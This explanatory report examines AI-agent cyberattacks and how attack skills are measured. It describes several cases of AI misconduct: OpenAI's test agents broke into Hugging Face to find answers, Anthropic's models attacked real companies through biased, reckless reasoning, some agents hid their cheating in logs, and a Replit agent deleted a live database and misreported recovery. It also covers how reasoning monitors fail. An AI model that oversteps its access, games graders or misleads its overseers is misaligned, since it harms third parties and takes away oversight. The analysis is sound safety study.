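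Other firms saw a smaller increase or none. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as in October 2025, although Sophos billed 23 percent more hours, which suggests each incident took more work. Rapid7 counted 41 percent more incidents, but its vice president Christiaan Beek said the number had been climbing all year and severe incidents had not increased. Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. If agents had caused a sudden jump everywhere in October, Sophos and Huntress would probably have seen it too. More likely, the surge was real but uneven, and some of it began before ARTEX existed.

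Even a moderate rise in cases can exceed the capacity of a firm that was already busy. Suppose a firm can handle 100 cases a month and normally gets 90, so it turns nobody away. If cases rise by 50 percent, it gets 135 and has to refuse 35. Something like this seems to have happened to Sygnia. On 29 October it turned away as many victims in one day as it had from January to June, according to its chief executive, Guy Segal. The number of refusals is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks, but refusals matter a great deal to the victims, who must face an intruder without expert help. In mid-November, Hogg (2026) reported in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* that Greg Davison had spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and had also found the response firms at capacity.

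The criminals also had a backlog. Segal told Reuters that when an American firm agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. This fits the finding in Anthropic's cases that people still did the work of turning stolen data into money, so agents can increase the number of break-ins without increasing the number of people available to negotiate ransoms.

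### Only speed and scale?

CISA wrote that the frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Microsoft and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had said much the same about techniques, according to Cornelißen. The campaign that Amazon uncovered is the best test of that statement.

Amazon's researchers found an attacker's Cairn server on 10 September. The attacker had left it open to the internet without a login, so the researchers could read its whole history. According to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026), the campaign began on 8 September and ran for about 48 hours. The attacker gave the AI agents a list of university servers in East Asia, told them to gain access, and let them choose each step.

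Most attempts failed. The agents took 148 steps over about 16 hours trying to get into one university's database, and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on another server. Neither attempt worked. On a third server, they found a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. About 11 minutes after they began to map the application, they were writing files to the server, and they eventually took full control of the server. The attacker then used the same flaw to break into a second university.

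Amazon had "high confidence" that this was a zero-day, because it could find no fix, advisory or earlier mention of the flaw in any vulnerability database. That is good evidence, though somebody could have known of the flaw and kept quiet. Amazon linked the campaign to China with only moderate confidence, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, a server clock set to Chinese time and the choice of victims. A careful impostor could have faked the prompts and the clock setting.

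The case supports half of CISA's statement. The technique wasn't new, since security researchers have known about this kind of flaw for decades and a human expert who looked at MONAI Label might well have found it. But the vulnerability was new, and CISA itself had added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 23 November, a week before the alert, and had given federal agencies until 26 November to patch it. CISA's claim that the frameworks don't change the vulnerabilities attackers target is a fair summary of most cases, and the NCSC also reported old weaknesses, but it goes too far as a general rule.

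Prompt patching could not have helped the two universities, because no patch existed yet. Amazon reported the flaw to the tool's maintainers, who repaired it. Amazon also worked with a government partner to notify the affected organisations. CISA did not issue its order to agencies until more than ten weeks after the attack.

Greater speed can also change which flaws attackers find. Few experts would spend days looking for an unknown flaw in a medical labelling tool at a university, because the likely reward is too small. An agent that has already failed for 16 hours elsewhere can look there with little extra effort. Agents that search enough obscure places will find new flaws even if they are no cleverer than the people they replace. One confirmed case doesn't show how often this happens, and the 11 minutes don't include the hours of failure around them. Eyal Sela, who studied Cairn at Gambit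 Security, told Greig that the tool worries him more than ARTEX because it is general-purpose and so harder to predict.

### Loud and fast

Zorz, drawing on the NCSC's guidance, writes that the frameworks "trade stealth for speed". Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour. A careful human intruder would avoid that much activity, because every command could set off an alarm.

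The trade makes sense for the attacker if the work ends before anybody reacts to the alert. In an invented example, a security tool raises an alert after one minute, an analyst reads it 40 minutes later, and the manager who can disconnect the server needs another hour to decide. Agents that take the data in half an hour finish before the analyst reads the alert. An intruder who spreads the same work over three weeks and sets off a single alert on the second day gives the same team 19 days to find out. Setting off alerts puts an attacker at very little risk if the organisation responds slowly, and at none if nobody reads them.

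It isn't settled how easy the agents are to detect. Italy's response team warned that each action, taken alone, looks like normal traffic. Defenders have to look at the source, frequency and order of requests, and at how much data moves. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reported a similar view from Amazon executives, who said that attackers can blend in even though the tools leave recognisable traces. These accounts are consistent if it is the volume of activity that makes the agents noticeable. A single attempt is unremarkable, but 270 in an hour should attract attention, so CISA tells defenders to watch for high-volume bursts.

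The noise may not last, and Zorz qualifies the observation with "for now". Detection matters less to an extortion gang, which reveals itself anyway when it sends its demand, than to a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for years and loses the whole operation if discovered. State-backed groups that use ARTEX therefore have the most reason to make it quieter, or to use it only for the first break-in and continue by hand.

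### Cheap attention

Cheap agents make small targets worth attacking (Section 1). In Zorz's account, Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, adds that being obscure or unusual no longer protects anybody. Roth argues that agents make it practical for an attacker to go through an ordinary organisation's custom-built applications, forgotten web addresses and even archived versions of its website.

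A small firm might use a booking system that the owner's nephew wrote in 2014. The system might be full of holes, but before AI agents, scanners had no instructions for finding them and no expert would bother to look. An agent can read and test an unfamiliar program, which makes the booking system one of the firm's weakest points. Roth's remedy is "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what outsiders can reach to what people need for their work. This may suit small organisations better than most security advice, since they don't need a team of analysts to take an old system offline.

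Small victims are also less likely to get help. An incident response firm that has to turn somebody away will probably serve its regular customers first, and a business with ten employees rarely has a standing contract.

There is still little evidence that small organisations have suffered most. The Swiss agency mentioned small and medium-sized companies among its five cases, Gambit Security found Cairn in use against online retailers, and Rapid7 saw lower-level intrusions rise while severe ones held steady. But a lower-level intrusion can happen at a large company, and no official figures are broken down by victim size. Small firms are also the least likely to notice an intruder or tell anyone, so even if Roth is right, they may be slow to appear in the counts.

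## How can a careless deployment become a break-in?

The best-documented break-in by AI agents so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a security test on its own models and they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and for more than a week nobody at OpenAI knew that they had.

### The test that reached Hugging Face

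OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a software flaw. When OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on 21 July, it said it had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its products this way because it wanted to measure the models' full ability to attack. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access, but the isolation failed.

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same month, also took part. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, except the time of containment, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later account.

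| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed activity of this kind at about the same time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It took the service offline and rebuilt it. |
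| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its security tests, and agents reached the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Its security team cut off their network access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which it had reported to law enforcement. It didn't know who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. |
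| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led the company to stop ExploitGym. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted publicly that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's research systems and was unrelated to Hugging Face. If the agents hadn't attacked those systems, OpenAI might have found out from Hugging Face, whose investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Until it knew the source, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the break-in was a failed experiment or a criminal attack.

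Responders were also slow compared with the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03. By 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37.

Hugging Face caught the intruder sooner, but not immediately. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions fell on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, according to noze's daily breakdown. Several security tools had raised signals, but nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had contributed to the delay.

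The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials for internal services and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's detailed account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. All five appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

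The agents were looking for the answers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that the agents sent destructive commands to the company's cloud services only as trial runs that changed nothing. Hugging Face was lucky, because an extortion gang with the same access would have found far more worth taking and had no reason to be careful.

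### Impossible tasks and ignored alerts

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They began looking for solutions elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might host them.

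Most of these agents already had an answer that would have passed. They had found the test's published grading rules, which also check whether a model used the intended method, and they kept going to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that all this effort did not improve the agents' scores.

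Switching off the filters made sense, because the test couldn't measure how well a model attacks if the model refused to try. The lack of monitoring is harder to justify, since OpenAI could have watched the test without weakening the models. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. According to OpenAI, the version it used in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

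People also missed chances. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in late May. When an alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders correctly traced it to agents misusing an internal service during ExploitGym. But they seem to have treated the incident as a test that had gone wrong rather than as an intrusion by OpenAI's own agents.

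OpenAI locked away the research model and, by 25 July, had stopped training and running it. It isolated its tests more strictly. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. It has also begun rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

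In June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. The most useful change since then may be a rule about the most severe alerts. When staff receive one, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. A fourth incident came to light in August, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

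All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
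- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abort its task.

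Anthropic missed the fourth case at first because its search had skipped a set of records. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developer intends). The models' output had described their surroundings as simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted this as the reason for the attacks. It noted with cautious optimism that only the newest of the three models had stopped.

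Anthropic withdrew much of this judgment in September and now sees two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm.

Its experiments with Mythos 5 support the change. Researchers edited the evidence in front of the model and restarted it from points partway through the incident. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but interpreted it differently when the correct interpretation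 would have meant giving up the task.

Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In July, the internal model had seemed to set a good example by deciding to stop. But it usually continued the attack when the researchers re-ran its case, so Anthropic now thinks that decision may have been luck.

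Anthropic also built a simulated version of the problem that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is real but hard to interpret, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

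Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but some of OpenAI's models tampered with their outputs or logs to hide cheating from an automatic grader. OpenAI found little sign that these models were trying to deceive people.

Anthropic's software for checking models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's explanation led the software to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI relies heavily on the same kind of monitoring. It works best when the model writes plainly about what it is doing, as OpenAI's agents mostly did, and less well when the model's reasoning wrongly justifies its actions. Anthropic's other safeguards did better in the same exercise, and the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July cases.

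### How long the operators took to notice

Other developers had similar incidents. Axios reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models had broken into real systems during testing. In September The Indian Express reported, in "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", that Google had also confirmed a case. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed a related incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions, so a correct description of its environment is evidently not enough to prevent a model from taking such actions.

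The table compares the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic's fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measuring attack skill | Measuring attack skill | Measuring attack skill |
| Missing precaution | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and action on earlier alerts | A check of the internet connection, live monitoring, and clear limits on targets | The same check and limits |
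| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, from its own records | Anthropic, from its own records |
| Delay before the operator knew | 9 days | About 3 months for the earliest | About 7 months |

OpenAI's delay was the shortest, probably in part because its incident was the largest. Thousands of actions against a company with its own security team are hard to overlook. Anthropic's models used simple means, such as guessing weak passwords, against less prepared organisations, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. An operator that waits for complaints could therefore never learn of a break-in, and Anthropic might never have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet.

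The companies also had unusually good records. Anthropic keeps full transcripts of its tests, so it could review what its models had done in January. A small firm that runs an agent on a laptop may not have any such records.

### Ordinary work with too much access

Most organisations never ask an agent to break into anything, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's view is open to some doubt, because OpenAI's investigation also found agents overreaching in tasks unrelated to security.

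One of them had to fill in a spreadsheet using files that it couldn't reach. It tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access but failed. Another had to publish a post on a practice social network and make it show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights over the whole machine, used them to take control, and changed the time. The training system then rewarded it for completing the task.

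A browser doesn't need administrator rights to publish a post. Without those rights, the agent would probably have had to report, correctly, that the task was impossible. The remedy, which security specialists call "least privilege", is to give each person or program only the access that the job requires.

The best-known case in business is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent made by the coding company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases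 separate from live ones.

Lemkin had relied on telling the agent what not to do, and Replit's remedy was to restrict what it could do. An instruction makes an unwanted action less likely, but an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, however badly the agent misreads the instruction.

The difference grows with use. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent does something destructive in one task out of 10,000. A person who gives it five tasks a day would have an accident less than once every five years on average, while a company that runs 500 a day would have one every 20 days. At that rate the company can't depend on the agent's good behaviour, so it matters how much each accident can destroy.

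People make the same mistake with accounts that no agent uses. According to noze's summary, the worst day of the Hugging Face intrusion depended on a shared service account. A configuration error had given the account administrator access to several groups of servers, so a single stolen credential was enough to get into all of them.

### Openings for somebody else

An agent with too much access is most dangerous when outsiders can reach it. OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their e-mail, files and chat accounts, became popular in January 2026. By the end of that month, Censys, a company that maps the internet, had counted more than 21,000 installations visible from the internet. This figure needs the same caution as the 1,400 exposed copies of ARTEX in section 3, because a visible installation may still require a password. The number open to anybody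 was probably much smaller.

An attacker who takes over such an agent doesn't need to break into the owner's e-mail, because the owner has already connected the agent to it. The attacker's actions also look like the agent's usual work. If the agent reads incoming messages, hidden instructions like those in the invoice in section 1 may be enough to take it over.

OpenAI's agents benefited from several strangers' carelessness. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left an application open to the internet without a login, and the agents took it over and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's own platform remained secure. The agents also found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset. A criminal's agents would have found the same things if they had searched the same places.

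In section 1's inequality, an exposed agent or password raises *p*, the chance of success, and too much access raises *V*, the value of getting in. If the chance doubled and the value tripled for the thief in that section who attacked small firms, the average return would rise from $20 to $120 per attempt, and the profit from $10 to $110, without any improvement in the thief's agent.

A runaway agent can also create openings for later intruders. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a secret key and attack code that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A criminal could have used them just as well. Cleaning up after an accident like this therefore takes as much work as cleaning up after an attack. OpenAI's responders removed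 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and rebuilt the whole group of servers.

### The operator or the model?

McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. On this view, the companies failed to contain dangerous software, and there is good evidence that this is right. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

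But models in the same position didn't all behave alike. Some of OpenAI's agents came across other agents' plans and refused to join in, and one wrote in its reasoning that what it saw was "clearly unethical". Anthropic's newer models did harm less than half as often as Mythos 5 in the same simulated exercise. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

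I̶t seems wrong to divide the blame into percentages.

Each break-in required both a gap in the precautions and a model that would exploit it, so fixing either would have prevented the harm. The more useful question is who could have removed each cause.

OpenAI and Anthropic had each trained the model they were testing, so each was responsible for both the model and the test. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings, so the company itself had caused part of what looks like the model's fault. Anthropic looked for a similar cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single one.

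When an ordinary firm uses an agent, the firm and the model's developer have different responsibilities. An accountancy firm can't retrain the model it rents, but it can decide which files the agent may open. The developer can make the model more cautious, but doesn't know which passwords the firm has handed over. Replit had some of both responsibilities because it supplied the agent and the environment it worked in, so it could fix a problem that Lemkin could not.

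It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that hacking a website is a crime only if it's done knowingly. But Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the main US hacking law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that got out of its author's control in 1988. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

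Ignorance will also be a weaker excuse from now on. In April 2026, Anthropic could perhaps be forgiven for trusting a partner's assurance that a test had no internet connection, but any company that tests an attacking agent after July knows what can happen if nobody checks the connection.

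## How fast are AI attack skills growing?

Developers and governments run attack tests, like the ones that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic, to learn what models can do before criminals find out, and to track how quickly that is changing. Many measure progress by the time horizon, meaning how long a task a model can handle. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and security researchers now use it to measure attack skills.

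### From task times to a doubling time

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths and time human experts on them.
2. They run each model on the tasks, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds.
3. For each model, they fit a curve to its success rate against task length. The curve slopes down, because models fail more often on longer tasks.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent if they want a stricter standard.
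5. They plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential, a curve that doubles again and again in the same amount of time.

The curve in step 3 is usually a logistic one. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *L*, and *H* is the 50 percent horizon, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*H* / *L*).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and *b* sets how much the odds improve when a task is half as long. If *H* is two hours and *b* is 0.69, the odds double with each halving, so they are even at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 (an 80 percent chance) at half an hour. This model therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50 percent and half an hour at 80 percent, and it's easy to mistake the two figures for results from different models. Neither figure is the time the model itself takes, which may be much shorter.

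The exponential in step 5 is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would succeed 80 percent of the time at attack tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The table starts from there and uses the two doubling times that AISI has published.

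| Time since start | Horizon if *d* = 8 months | Horizon if *d* = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 1 year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 2 years | about 2 hours | about 9 hours |

The doubling-time estimates would be hard to tell apart after six months, but their forecasts differ by a factor of four after two years.

### Faster than the first estimates

AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, with the later estimate counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, left open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

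The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to METR's estimates for ordinary software tasks, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes as a doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran its own study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The longer figure fits the growth in the 50 percent horizon, from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is a 360-fold increase, or about 8.5 doublings in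 seven years, roughly one every ten months.

An earlier study gives reason for caution about these numbers. In June 2025, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* put the best models' 50 percent horizon at 6 minutes, doubling about every 5 months. Extending Lyptus's later trend back to the models of spring 2025 gives a horizon of nearly an hour. The two estimates of the speed of progress are fairly close, but the estimates of the horizon itself differ by a factor of about nine. Sean Peters, who wrote the June study, acknowledged clear weaknesses in it when he and Jack Payne set out to extend the work. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) noted that each model had had only a single attempt. He had also estimated the human times rather than measured them.

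Errors in task times can make the estimated level of AI skill wrong without affecting the estimated speed of growth. If researchers think every task takes an expert twice as long as it does, every horizon will be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time won't change. The doubling time is wrong only if the errors differ between short and long tasks, and there is some reason to worry that they do. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for those. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on software tasks, found that human time is a good overall guide to how difficult tasks are for AI, but that the relationship has a notable kink at the short end, between 2 and 30 minutes.

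The more immediate problem is that the tasks are too easy for the models. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. A model's horizon is estimated from how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so it can't be estimated for a model that never fails. AISI could still publish figures for these models only because it limits how much text a model may process on each task.

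### How much the budget matters

That limit is 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Tight limits used to make little difference because, as AISI explained earlier in 2026, many older models soon lost track of what they were doing, and a bigger budget mostly just raised the cost. Newer models use the extra tokens productively. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

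A factor of 3.4 is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress on Lyptus's recent trend. A researcher who chooses the larger budget can therefore make the same model look as if it came out ten months later.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found something similar in July. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the 80 percent horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. (Even the lower figure is already beyond the 94 minutes that the table predicts for September 2026 from Sonnet 4.5's release a year before, though Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the strongest attackers of its day, so part of that lead is not real progress.)

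The token budget also affects the measured growth rate. Longer tasks need more tokens, very roughly in proportion to the time a person would take: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, the ones that separate new models from old. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

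The figure a defender should use depends on the attacker. The low token limit allows fair comparisons with older models, but attackers don't have to keep to it. A spy agency after one ministry's files could use billions of tokens. A thief attacking thousands of small firms has to watch the cost of each attempt, so the low-budget horizon may be more accurate in that case.

### A 32-step intrusion

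Horizons are measured on separate puzzles, but each step of an intrusion depends on the one before. AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether models can complete a whole chain of steps. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. None of the models AISI tested finished it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

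Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. These are some of the results since then, each from ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Reported | Complete runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | by August | 1 |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from AISI's findings in Anthropic's system card, as quoted by onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 and Mythos had both got stuck on the ordinary computers that come before the control system.

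Complete runs can go from rare to routine without any dramatic change in the model. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the run, a model that got each step right 93 percent of the time would finish one run in ten, and a model that managed 98.4 percent would finish six in ten. Real models can retry a step, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they are a reason not to read too much into a jump from one complete run in ten to six.

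### Results since the summer

AISI had published no newer doubling time by late November 2026, so the question it left open in May needs other evidence. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model writes an exploit for a flaw it already knows about. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws, because companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them.

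The jump doesn't look like a one-off. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios built by the security firm Irregular, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, Mythos Preview scored 29 percent in spring 2026, and Mythos 5 scored 37 percent in June. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported 59 percent for that OpenAI model, released in September, and 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. Comparing different companies' models gives only a rough trend, but OpenAI more than doubled its own score in about two months.

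Irregular also tested Astra on real, current software and hardware in which nobody had planted a flaw. It solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted these challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol's best results were on the hard ones. Experts' difficulty ratings were evidently a poor guide to what these models could do, at least below the top difficulty level. This is a concern for time-horizon estimates, which are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models.

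OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack a browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Astra took less than 12 hours to succeed against the operating system.

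Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents, gave it the source code and tested it on a few chosen targets. The two organisations may also define "hardened" differently. OpenAI has withheld the product names and details, which is reasonable because some systems may still be unpatched, but it means outsiders can't yet tell whether the findings conflict.

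High scores can also come from memory or cheating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and used two zero-days. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber tests. A small budget can also make a score too low, but there's no reason to expect this to cancel out the effect of cheating.

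### Agents against professionals

A more direct way to judge agents is to give them the same job as people. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, using a working university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professional penetration testers $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws. They gave the same task to several existing agents and to their own, ARTEMIS (not the ARTEX of section 3), and counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work.

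Each flaw earned points for technical complexity plus a severity bonus, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. The best of the ten professionals scored 111.4, and the better version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2. Nine of ARTEMIS's eleven reports described real flaws and two were false alarms, while most of the professionals made no false reports.

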